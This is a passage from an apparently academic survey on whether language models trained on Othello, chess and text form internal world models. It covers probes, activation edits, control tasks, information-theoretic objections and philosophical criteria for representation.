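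So the doubt about nonlinear probes was partly justified. Li and colleagues' probe probably computed part of the answer itself, since it had to convert "mine" and "yours" into colours. But that conversion requires only knowing whose turn it is. The model had already done the difficult part, determining which discs have flipped over dozens of moves, and a linear probe could read the result from the model's activations.

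The relabelling also makes it more plausible that the code is the network's own. Li and colleagues had looked for the colours a human spectator would notice, and linear probes couldn't find them. The scheme that works, coding discs as mine and yours, suits the network's task better. The rules are the same for both players, so one procedure for finding legal moves works on every turn. Some evidence for this scheme doesn't depend on probes. Nanda and colleagues looked at Othello-GPT's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and found some that attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others that attend only to the opponent's.

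Nanda and colleagues also simplified the editing. Instead of adjusting the activations over many steps, they added a fixed list of numbers, taken from the probe, that pushes a square towards "mine", "yours" or "empty". The table gives the average number of errors on the altered board, counted as before.

| Edit | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc by gradient descent, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
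| Flip a disc by gradient descent, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Edit by addition, after move 30 (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Subtract the signal that a disc has just flipped (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.49 |

The last row shows that Othello-GPT, unexpectedly, also encodes which discs the latest move flipped. Removing that signal for a disc changes the network's predictions much as unflipping the disc would. The network can't be updating its board by applying these flips one move at a time, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only 8 layers.

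Nanda and colleagues caution against concluding too much from linearity, because researchers can project their own preconceptions onto a network. They give the example of a neuron that encodes the square of the distance between two objects. It seems to encode distance nonlinearly, but Newton's law of gravitation uses squared distance, so the neuron could equally be encoding that more natural quantity linearly. A successful linear probe shows that a distinction is easy to read from the network, but researchers must still decide whether "mine" and "yours" are the right names for it. The edits support these names, because they change the network's predicted legal moves exactly as expected if the names are right.

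They also found that the board representation does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Edits to the board representation still work that late in the game, so the network seems to use the board alongside some quicker method. Whether the representation is one coherent state or a collection of local rules, such as those described in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), is a separate dispute.

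### Replications and a stricter baseline

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own Othello networks, with one to eight layers. In the largest, a linear probe that classified pieces as "mine" or "yours" reached 99.5% accuracy, while one that classified them as black or white stayed near 75%, so the finding isn't limited to one trained network.

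The smallest networks that Hazineh and colleagues tested suggest that a probe can read a board the network doesn't use. A network with a single layer and a single attention head chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from single-layer networks. But when the researchers edited that board, the single-layer networks' predictions didn't change accordingly, while those of four-layer networks did. Even in the eight-layer network, edits had the most effect in the middle layers and none in the last two, where the probe was about as accurate as anywhere but the network seems to have finished using the board.

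The beaker result had shrunk once Kim and Schuster set aside the beakers whose contents were easy to guess, and Othello needs the same check. Some discs never flip, and a probe could get those right simply by assigning each disc to the player who placed it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes judging every probe between a floor, which is what simple facts about the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could do with the whole input. The measure is

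(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg reexamined well-known probing studies of language models by comparing their results with a baseline computed from the input text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

Two results from Nanda and colleagues provide a partial check for Othello. Guessing each square's most likely state at that point in the game was right 61.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the linear probe. A linear probe could also identify the discs flipped by the latest move, none of which would be found by a method that assumed discs never flip. It scored up to 97 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms.

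By 2026, researchers were building on the result. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses Othello-GPT as one of its cases of machine understanding and comes with a small-scale replication. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) applies the disc-flipping test to standard Othello and three variants with different rules, keeping the model and analysis the same so that any difference in results must come from the game.

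The original probes treated the 64 squares as 64 unrelated facts, which left open whether the directions they found share structure. The facts themselves are related, since "my disc on D3" shares a square with "your disc on D3" and an owner with "my disc on E3." *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) reports that the directions do share structure. A network that separates squares from owners in this way represents something closer to a board than to a list of unrelated facts.

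### A claimed counterexample to Bender and Koller

All these probes depend on labels. A researcher who can see the board has to show the probe which activations go with which position, so a critic could say that the researcher supplies the connection between network and board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tried to do without labels in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*.

"Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis" reports training seven language models on Othello transcripts: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of synthetic games, every model made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary language didn't help, and often made the models slower to learn the game.

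Yuan and Søgaard then tested whether different models had learned the same thing, using a method from machine translation. If English and French words form similar patterns in two language models, it may be possible to rotate one pattern onto the other and so match the words without a dictionary. They applied this method to the activations of two Othello models. They trained a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's, along with a classifier to distinguish mapped activations from genuine ones. They trained the map to make the classifier fail, then refined it by pairing up the closest matches. They did not use any information about which activations came from the same position.

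They report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding". The highest similarity score they report for a pair of models is slightly lower, at 97.2% for BART and Mistral, and the lowest is 72.6% for LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They conclude that a model trained only to play Othello can identify the right positions on a board, and that this is a counterexample to Bender and Koller's argument from the picture test, the one with the jumping dogs.

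But Yuan and Søgaard's experiment uses no boards or pictures. It maps one model to another, and both learned from the same kind of move list, in the same notation. This is like matching two people's private notes on the same Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which can show that they organized the words alike but not that either knows what a word stands for. To meet Bender and Koller's test, Yuan and Søgaard would have to match a model trained on moves to one trained separately on images of boards, which they leave to future work.

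The comparison also assumes that the two models are similar because both represent the board. They might instead share simpler features of the transcript, such as how many moves the players have made or which squares are taken. A comparison with untrained models would help to settle this, but the reported scores don't include one. This possibility is somewhat worrying because the models that Yuan and Søgaard aligned had trained on only 20,000 games. On synthetic games, models with that much training made illegal top predictions between 24% and 38% of the time. BART and Mistral, the pair with the highest similarity, were wrong about a third of the time, so two models can evidently be very similar without tracking the board well.

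Even if someone added pictures, structure alone would not determine which square each token refers to, because an Othello board has symmetries. The starting position looks the same after a half-turn or a reflection across either diagonal. Each of these changes turns a legal game into another legal game, and random play makes the two equally likely. A model trained on random games therefore has no information that ties the token C5 to one square on a photographed board rather than to any of its three symmetric counterparts. Games between people might provide that information if players have habits about where to open. But the example shows on a small scale why a model can have the right structure and still lack reference.

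Yuan and Søgaard's method challenges one part of Bender and Koller's argument. They treat the picture test as impossible because nothing links the text to the photographs. Translation without a dictionary shows that two unlinked collections can sometimes be matched by their internal patterns. English also has far more varied patterns than Othello, with fewer symmetries. Whether the patterns in text and photographs are similar enough to be matched this way is a factual question that the Othello experiment doesn't test.

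Yuan and Søgaard's other evidence bears more directly on the layout of the board. They compared the numbers a model uses to represent each square's token. In their examples, the square whose numbers were closest to those of the model's preferred move was next to it on the board, although no model had received information about which squares were neighbours.

### Chess

Othello-GPT grew out of earlier work on chess. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) tested without a probe whether a network tracked the board. They wrote each move as a starting square and a destination, without naming the piece, so "f1b5" moves whatever is on f1 to b5. Given part of a game followed by "f1", the network predicts where that piece will go. It can reliably predict a legal destination only if it has kept track of what is on f1 and what stands in its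 way.

Toshniwal and colleagues trained a network with the design of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on chess games between people. They then tested whether, after at least 51 moves, it could name a legal destination for the piece the player moved next. It did so 74.0% of the time after training on 15,000 games, 92.9% after 50,000 and 97.7% after 200,000. When they asked about pieces that could legally move but that the player had left alone, the best network's accuracy fell to 91.9%, perhaps because real games contain few examples of pointless moves.

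Toshniwal and colleagues ran a second test, in which the prompt ends with a letter such as N and the network has to give the square of a knight. The best network was right at least 99.6% of the time. A network can take this test only if its training transcripts sometimes name the pieces, so they added the letters to 15% of moves for the largest training set. The letters give the network a little direct information about the board, which makes the result weaker evidence about form alone. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) goes much further and trains networks on the complete board. It can show which kinds of network are able to track a game, but not whether predicting moves is enough to make them track it.

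Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, returned to training on moves alone and examined the network's internal representations. Linear methods had worked on the Othello-GPT network trained on random games, but not on the one trained on human games. If networks represent the board clearly only when they are trained on millions of games sampled evenly from every possibility, the finding would have little bearing on models trained on text, which people write for their own purposes. Karvonen suspected that the human Othello dataset was too small. Far more chess games are available, so he trained on 16 million of them from the website Lichess.

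His networks, of 25 and 50 million parameters, read the games one character at a time in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time and took 64% of the points against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, which is roughly the level of a club player. In a sample of 100 of the network's games, every game differed from all those in the training data by the tenth turn, so it wasn't replaying old games.

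Linear probes, with pieces labelled as mine or yours, classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger network and 74.7% in an untrained one. Karvonen then removed a piece that the network was about to move from its internal board, by subtracting the corresponding direction from the activations, and had the network predict a move again from the same transcript. Its moves were legal on the board with that piece missing 92.0% of the time, compared with 40.5% without the edit. The edit was less clean than those in Othello, and made some other pawns harder for the probe to read. Even so, it shows that a network can form a usable representation of the board from games that people played to win.

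Human games also differ from random games in that their players vary in strength. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 69.3% on an untrained one. The transcripts never included ratings, so the network presumably picks up a player's strength from differences in the moves that strong and weak players make.

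To test whether the network's representation of skill affected its play, Karvonen averaged the activations from 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weak ones, and added the difference to the network as it played. This barely helped from the normal starting position, raising the larger network's score against Stockfish from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting the difference cut the score to 11.9%. Adding the difference helped much more when games began with 20 random moves, raising the score from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen's explanation is that random moves look like weak play, so the network predicts more weak moves. This fits the skill probe's results, which classified 99.4% of these games as low in skill.

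This result bears on the intent reading of the form-only claim, because a player's strength is a fact about the player, not the board. A system trained only on moves recovered some information about it. Still, knowing that a player is strong falls far short of knowing what she intends by a particular chess move.

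## The objection that recovered states are only functions of the input

In *Does AI Understand the World?*, Andrew Ng takes the Othello experiments to show that language models "figure out what the world really is like rather than blindly parrot words". A sceptic can accept every measurement and still reject his conclusion. Othello-GPT received a list of moves, and the position of every disc follows from those moves. On this view, a network that computes the board has only turned one arrangement of symbols into another, so it still models only form.

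The experimenters themselves accept the objection's main premise, that the recovered states are functions of the input. Belinda Li and colleagues note that the opening description in each Alchemy passage makes it possible, in principle, to compute the contents of every beaker after every instruction. Kenneth Li and colleagues describe the Othello board as a nonlinear function of the moves that is straightforward to program, which is part of why they thought it a natural target for a probe.

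Parts of this objection are easier to find than a full statement of it. Bender and Koller don't make it. Their paper predates both experiments and argues from what is missing in the training data. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* cites them when it raises the question of whether state tracking is an illusion, but that question goes beyond what they argued. The parts come mostly from researchers who doubt probing in general, many of whom were studying grammar. Some point out that activations can't contain information that the text lacked. Others suspect that the probe works out the answer by itself. Another complaint is that the researcher's labels, such as "black disc" or "empty chest", supply the connection between the activations and a world. People often treat these arguments as one, but they need different answers.

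### Ten swaps and a coin

Suppose a coin starts under the left cup in a row of three, and somebody makes ten swaps. Each swap exchanges two cups (left and middle, middle and right, or left and right), and the coin moves with its cup. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of swaps, but the coin can end up in only three places.

One way to find the coin is to use a lookup table with a row for each possible list of swaps. Lists of ten swaps need 59,049 rows, and an eleventh swap would increase that to 177,147. A learner that relies on such a table can answer only for lists it has already seen.

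A running computation needs much less. It stores the coin's current place and updates it after each swap. The update rule has nine lines, one for each combination of place and swap, and the same nine lines work for a thousand swaps.

Transformers can also merge neighbouring swaps before locating the coin, as the networks in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* did with the rearrangements they were given. Each merged move is one of six possible rearrangements of the cups, so this method is also compact. But it represents the combined effect of consecutive swaps, so the network may never represent where the coin was halfway through.

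Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the raw list of swaps, without using the network. Wherever the coin is, one of the three possible swaps leaves it there, and each of the other two moves it to a different one of the remaining places. Someone who knows only nine of the ten swaps therefore knows nothing about where the coin ended up. A linear probe gives each swap a score and adds up the scores. Because no swap carries any information on its own, a linear probe trained in the usual way on all the lists would be right one time in three. A more powerful probe could do better, but only by memorizing the table or learning to track the coin through the swaps.

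If a network has already tracked the coin's location and its activations encode the final place consistently, a linear probe could learn to read it from a handful of examples.

### No more information than the text

Information theory measures how much one thing reveals about another. The *mutual information* between a property T and a representation R is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for somebody who knows R. Before anyone sees the swaps, the coin is equally likely to end up in each of three places, an uncertainty of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The list of swaps removes all of it, so the list contains 1.58 bits about the coin, which is all there is.

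According to the *data-processing inequality*, no function c can increase this quantity:

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

A network's activations are a function of its input. Processing the input can lose information but can't add any, so the activations can't contain more information about the coin, or an Othello board, than the input did.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) take this further in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, arguing that two different sentences will practically never produce exactly the same activations, because there are far more possible lists of numbers than sentences. In principle, then, somebody could recover the sentence from its activations, so the network loses no information either. BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, and a perfect probe would reveal something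 about language but nothing about BERT.

Their proof is about syntax, but it also applies to world states and doesn't depend on training. A perfect probe would recover the Othello board from a trained network, from a network with random parameters and from the list of moves alone.

Nonlinear probes read the board accurately from Othello-GPT but did far worse on an untrained copy. If they only measured how much information about the board was present, they should have done equally well on both.

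Pimentel and colleagues found the same gap in their own experiments. In eleven languages, they estimated how much information multilingual BERT contained about parts of speech, and how much was in a baseline that represents each word the same way wherever it occurs. BERT's activations also identify the word, so they should contain at least as much of this information as the baseline. But the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of the languages, and in most of the others BERT appeared to contain less information than the baseline, which the inequality rules out. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data, which kept the probes from extracting all the information.

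They concluded that probing research should focus on *ease of extraction* but didn't offer a way to measure it. Two other papers do. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to convey the correct labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed for the probe itself. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) measures the information available to an agent that has to learn from a limited number of examples. Under that measure, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so a network can make its input more informative. This measure fits the coin better, because the raw list and the trained network both contain 1.58 bits about the coin's place, but a linear probe can extract them only from the network.

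The argument from information is therefore sound, but it refutes only the claim that Othello-GPT added information about the board. The network instead turned the moves into activations from which a very simple function can recover the board. That may still count as modelling only form, but the data processing inequality gives no reason to think so.

### The network's work and the probe's

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe is learning the task itself rather than reading the answer from the model's states. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as a verb and "run" as a preposition. No language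 model could have learned these labels from text, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call predicting the random labels a *control task*, and they define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
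| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the large neural probe could learn nearly any labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a neural probe was slightly more accurate on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

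Selectivity can also change which layer of a model looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorizes. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

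Pimentel and colleagues reject selectivity as a way to choose probes. The best possible program for a control task just looks up the label each word had in training, so favoring high selectivity means favoring probes that are bad at memorizing, although memory is part of knowing a language. In their view, learning the task and extracting the information are the same thing, and researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different problem, which is that accuracy on random labels depends on the model as well as the probe. This accuracy fell substantially when the researchers switched from a trained model to one with random parameters.

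Control tasks are also hard to apply to world states. They work because words recur, so a probe that memorized a label for "dog" in training can reuse it in the test. Othello games soon diverge, so memorizing whole games would not help a probe with new ones. The more serious worry is that the probe itself learns the rules of the game and applies them to the moves.

Comparison with an untrained network is a better check on that, but a limited one, because some information is easy to decode even from an untrained network. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) altered activations and trained linear probes to decode information about the change. On networks with random parameters, the probes were right in 20.6% to 28.9% of cases on new text with numbered sentences, but in only 11.1% to 12.2% without the numbering. Part of what the probes had learned evidently depended on the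 layout of the text.

Belinda Li and colleagues found that their linear probe did little better on an untrained network than assuming that nothing changes, which suggests that the probe wasn't computing the beakers' contents itself. In another test, which they compare to a control task, the probe had to predict one object's state from the activations over a different object. In Alchemy, this did hardly better than guessing each beaker's most frequent final state. In TextWorld, however, the probe was almost as accurate with T5's activations over the wrong object (93.2%) as with those over the right one (94.6%). The model may spread information about each object across the passage, or the probe may be exploiting regularities of the game, and this test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

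Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is available. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a speech model in which a probe identified speakers with 94.5% accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3%. The higher accuracy for speakers does not show that the model relies more on who is speaking than on what they say.

An intervention is the better test of what a network relies on. In the example of the coin, a researcher could change the first swap so that the coin ends up somewhere else, then run the network on the altered list while copying in some of its activations from the original. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* measures the result of this kind of experiment as

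(patched − altered) / (original − altered)

where each term is how strongly the network favours the original answer over the altered one in that run. A score of 1 means that the copied activations fully restored the original answer, and a score of 0 means that they made no difference.

Interventions also help to show whether the network or the probe computed the state. Belinda Li and colleagues used no probe when they swapped one beaker's activations. In Othello, the probe does guide the edits, but if the probe alone had computed the board, it would be surprising for the edited network to predict almost exactly the moves that are legal on the altered board.

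The suspicion about probes therefore fails for Othello, and also for chess, where Karvonen's probes and edits gave similar results. It still counts against the original beaker result, because the probe almost always failed in the cases that Kim and Schuster thought required real tracking. There was little evidence that the network was doing that tracking.

### The researcher's labels

Even if the network computes the board state and the probe only reads it out, nothing in the activations is labeled "black disc". Kenneth Li and colleagues knew the board at each point in a game, and they trained the probe to match activations to that board. Critics in online discussions of Othello-GPT object that people who know what an Othello board is, rather than the network, identify the activations with the board. Bender and Koller's remark that a network's internal representations lack interpretations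 suggests a similar objection, though they weren't discussing these experiments.

Labels sort situations into groups and name the groups. The objection is right that the names are arbitrary, but wrong about the grouping. A researcher could label the coin's three places "Paris", "Rome" and "Oslo", and the probe would learn just as well. But if the researcher put each of the 59,049 lists of swaps into one of three groups at random, a probe trained on some of the lists would do no better than chance on the rest.

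The Othello experiments show that a researcher can choose the wrong labels. Linear probes did badly with "black" and "white" and almost perfectly with Nanda and colleagues' "mine" and "yours". If the labels supplied the whole connection between the network's states and the board, either pair should have worked. Millière and Buckner also stress that simple edits based on the second pair change the network's moves, which no choice of labels could do.

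*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* uses a comparison in which a crow calls out moves in a board game and a grid of seeds is laid out like the board. You may be the only one who recognizes the grid as a board, but the seeds were in that pattern before you looked, and the pattern affects the crow's calls whether or not you recognize it.

The naming of squares is also partly internal to the network. If a researcher edits what the probe reads as square D3, the network changes its predictions for the squares from which a player could trap a disc on D3. Its own outputs therefore tie that internal state to the token "D3". Tying the token to one square on an actual board still requires a human convention. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* calls such links *bridge principles* and holds that understanding requires stable ones. The paper uses examples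 in which these links are fairly transparent. It leaves language models for separate treatment because they raise two questions, whether the model understands language and whether that gives it an understanding of the world, and the answers may depend on different bridge principles.

The labels objection therefore still applies to reference, but it doesn't undermine the finding that the network's activations sort games by the state of the board and that the network uses this sorting. Yuan and Søgaard tried to do without labels, but their work doesn't answer the objection about reference because they matched one model of the moves to another and never to a board.

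### Perception is a function of its input too

When you see a cup on a table, your brain computes its location from the light reaching your eyes and what you already know. If being computable from the input made a state only about the input, you would see only patterns of light. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that works out its location on a floor plan from a camera image. That location is a function of the image, but it is still the robot's location in the room.

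Othello-GPT is more like a person who follows a chess game by listening to the moves. She works out the board position from the moves alone, and we would not conclude that she has learned only about the names of squares.

A sceptic could reply that she has seen chessboards before and so knows what the names stand for. This is a good reply, but it changes the objection to one about the network never having had any contact with a board. That objection would apply equally if nobody could compute the board from the moves.

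The sceptic could also object that a cup affects the light that reaches your eye, whereas the Othello board merely follows from the moves. But the board also affects the moves, because the program that generated the training games allowed only legal moves, and which moves are legal depends on the discs already on the board. Likewise, what is in the chest at one point in a story influences what a sensible author writes next.

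A glimpse of a room is still compatible with many arrangements of the things in it, so a perceiver has to go beyond the evidence. Othello-GPT doesn't have to, since a complete list of moves fixes the board exactly. But it would be odd to count this difference against the network, because better evidence for a state would then make the state less about the world.

The argument from information infers that a state is only about form because it is a function of the input. The comparison with perception shows that this inference fails. The comparison doesn't address the suspicion about probes, which concerns where the computation happens. It also doesn't prove that Othello-GPT's states are about a board. They might instead track some regularity in the transcripts that happens to coincide with the board, though that explanation needs its own evidence.

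### Excluding trivial world models

If every state is a function of some input, defenders have to explain why some states count as world models. They usually answer that such a state is explicit (a simple probe can read it), compact (it ignores differences between inputs that no longer matter) and used (the output depends on it). For the coin, a network would need to represent the coin's place in a form that a linear probe could read, represent all 19,683 lists that lead to the same place in the same way, and use that representation to produce its output.

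Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, all three of whom also worked on Othello-GPT, turned much of this into a definition. They start with a world W, which produces data X through some process of observation α. A network turns X into internal activations Z by a function f₁, and Z into outputs Y by a function f₂. The activations contain a world model M if there are two functions, φ from the world to M and g from the activations to M, such that

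φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

for every state w of the world. In other words, there are two routes to M and they agree. A researcher can look at the world and describe it in simplified form, or let the network process the data and read its activations with a probe. In Othello, φ takes the actual game to its current board, and g is the probe.

The equation alone is too easy to satisfy, because a researcher could choose any g, record what it returns for each state of the world, and define φ to return the same values. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. These might be linear functions for g and descriptions that a person would understand for φ.

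They acknowledge the argument from information. If g were very complex, they write, its success would show only that the data contained enough information to reconstruct M and that the network had preserved it, which is "largely a statement about the data". They add three more conditions to exclude trivial cases.

| Condition | What it requires | How a network in the coin example could fail |
|---|---|---|
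| Learned | No equally simple function gets M directly from the input | There is only one swap, so a linear probe can read the answer from the raw list |
| Emergent | No equally simple function gets M from the output | The network's task is to name the coin's place, so M is the output |
| Causal | Some varying aspect of the output depends on M | The network represents the coin's place but never uses it |

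The condition that a world model be *learned* best answers the sceptic's complaint, because it separates what the network computed from what was already easy to find in the data. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think that many impressive findings may fail this condition. Simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography and of some social relations, so finding such a map inside a language model doesn't show that the model learned it. Likewise, one can often reconstruct a physical system's full state by putting enough successive measurements of a single changing quantity side by side, so a network trained on those measurements may seem to have discovered a hidden state that was already in its data.

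It can be hard to compare what is "simple" for inputs and for activations, since they may contain very different numbers of values. For such cases, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest replacing f₁ with a random function and testing whether an equally simple probe can still find M. This is essentially the comparison with an untrained network, used here in place of a direct comparison of simplicity.

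A world model can be *causal* without determining everything the network does. In 2017, researchers found that a network trained only to predict the next character had a single neuron that tracked whether an Amazon review was positive or negative. By setting the neuron's value, they could make the network write praise or complaints, but they couldn't determine each character. A world model that fully determined the output would be *causally complete*. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg don't expect anyone to find one in a system like ChatGPT.

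They also deny that perfect performance is enough. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table of move sequences, but they think it unhelpful to call such a table a model of the game. Similarly, the table for the coin gives the right answer for every list, but the answer is the only thing in it that stands for the coin's place.

Othello-GPT does well by these standards on who owns each disc, but not on which squares are occupied. Kenneth Li and colleagues point out that occupancy is a linear function of the moves, so it isn't learned in this sense. Training did make ownership easy to read. On an untrained network, linear probes for black, white and empty did slightly worse than somebody who knew which squares were occupied and guessed the colours. The board representation also seems to be emergent, because many different boards allow the same next moves,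 and the edits show that it is causal. It isn't causally complete, since the network also seems to use quicker methods late in the game.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg count the Alchemy result as a *local* world model, one that applies only to a particular kind of input. They accept a probe that does much better than chance but is far from perfect. Kim and Schuster's analysis is a reason to be more cautious. Most of the probe's correct answers come from cases they class as trivial, and a simple function of the text might get many of those right. If so, much of what the probe recovered in Alchemy was not learned in the sense the definition requires.

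The definition doesn't answer the rest of the labels objection. The function φ describes the world in terms that people understand, and in the Amazon example φ is people's judgements of whether a review is positive. A network could therefore meet every condition and still depend on people to say which board, or which coin, its states are about.

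## The view that use and training decide what the states represent

On one view, a network's state represents whatever the network uses it to deal with, which training helps to determine and which doesn't depend on anybody's labels. Decoding a board or a map from the network's activations is therefore only a first step towards showing that the network represents it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observes that researchers take a probe's success as evidence of several different things, and that it isn't clear what they can infer from it.

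The philosophers who take this view disagree about whether text-trained models represent the world, but they mostly agree about what kind of evidence would settle the question.

### Information, use and the possibility of error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria for when a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be capable of being wrong about it. Millière and Buckner build on these criteria and explain how to test them, using the example of a model choosing between "is" and "are".

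A probe for whether the subject is singular or plural tests for *information*, and an intervention that erases this information tests for *use*.

Whether a state can *misrepresent* is harder to test, because misrepresentation requires a standard of correctness. Suppose flies activate a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees occasionally do too. If the state represents whatever activates it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. To count the response to a bee as a mistake, we have to know what the state is supposed to respond to. Many philosophers look for the answer in the state's history. If evolution preserved the state because it helped frogs catch flies, its function is to detect flies. Training could give states in a neural network their functions in a similar way.

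Given such a standard, researchers can examine errors. Suppose the model writes "are" after a singular subject. If it misrepresented the subject, the probe should read "plural", and editing the activations to "singular" should make the model write "is". Millière and Buckner would accept this as evidence, though not proof, that an incorrect state caused the mistake. They stress that probes and edits can't supply the standard of correctness. Without that standard, researchers can't distinguish a state that represents something from one that merely passes an effect along.

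Not everyone thinks misrepresentation belongs on the list. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), who propose criteria for beliefs in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, call it redundant for their purposes. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects it for a different reason. An accurate map of Toronto will reliably get you lost if you line it up the wrong way round, and a map that is right only about the highways will serve you well if you only take highways. A map's accuracy therefore doesn't by itself explain whether someone using it succeeds or fails. But Harding requires only that error be possible, and both maps meet that requirement because either can be wrong about Toronto, as the second one is.

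The criterion matters because what people write can differ from how things are. A state that could never be wrong about where a key is would be hard to distinguish from one that only registers the words "key" and "drawer".

### Colour, direction, space and time

Much of the evidence that text-trained models represent real things comes from structural correspondences. The best-known example from biology is the rat's place cells. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and the cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. The pattern of connections among the cells therefore mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings. In some models of navigation, the rat uses this pattern to find the shortest route to a goal.

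Abdou and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, looked for a similar mirroring of colour. They gave three text-trained models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, prompts containing colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive", and recorded the activations. They then tested whether words for similar colours produced similar activations by comparing the distances between activations with distances in CIELAB, a three-dimensional coordinate system in which colours that look alike are close together. The philosopher Iwan Williams, in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, reports that this comparison and a second method both found a modest but statistically significant match.

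Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether GPT-3 could use such relations by asking it to name colours from their RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light. The prompt included sixty examples from one part of the spectrum, such as [255, 165, 0] for orange, and the test colours came from another part. Yetman reports that the right name was among GPT-3's three most probable answers 34% of the time, but thinks this may understate its ability because the scoring required an exact match. For example, "wine" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "dark red".

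To rule out the possibility that GPT-3 had memorized colour codes from its training text, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space, which gave every name a new code but kept similar colours close together. GPT-3 did just as well, at 36%. When they assigned the codes at random, its accuracy fell to 13%. GPT-3 was evidently relying on how the colours relate to one another, since that was all the rotation preserved.

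They ran a similar experiment on directions, using grids of 0s that contained a single 1. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report that GPT-3, given examples of only northerly or easterly positions, could also describe southerly and westerly ones. It also handled rotated grids and grids of new sizes.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained linear probes on Llama 2 models' activations for the names of places and events. The probes could recover roughly where each place was and when each event happened. The method worked for both cities and landmarks, and rewording the prompt made little difference. The activations for events were ordered by date along the direction that the probe used for time. Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons that tracked location or date.

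The colour study by Abdou and colleagues and the study of space and time both found information in the models but did not show that the models used it. The geographical result also needs to be compared with the rough map that simple word counts already contain. Patel and Pavlick's experiment is better evidence of use, because GPT-3 had to apply the relations among colours to answer.

### Newman's problem

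Structural correspondences are very easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman explained why in 1928, when he objected to Bertrand Russell's view that we know the physical world only through its structure.

Let Z be a set of internal states and R a relation among them, such as "is close to". Take any set D that has the same number of members, and pair each state a with a member f(a) of D in any way you like. Now define a relation on D by

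R′ = {(f(a), f(b)) : (a, b) ∈ R}

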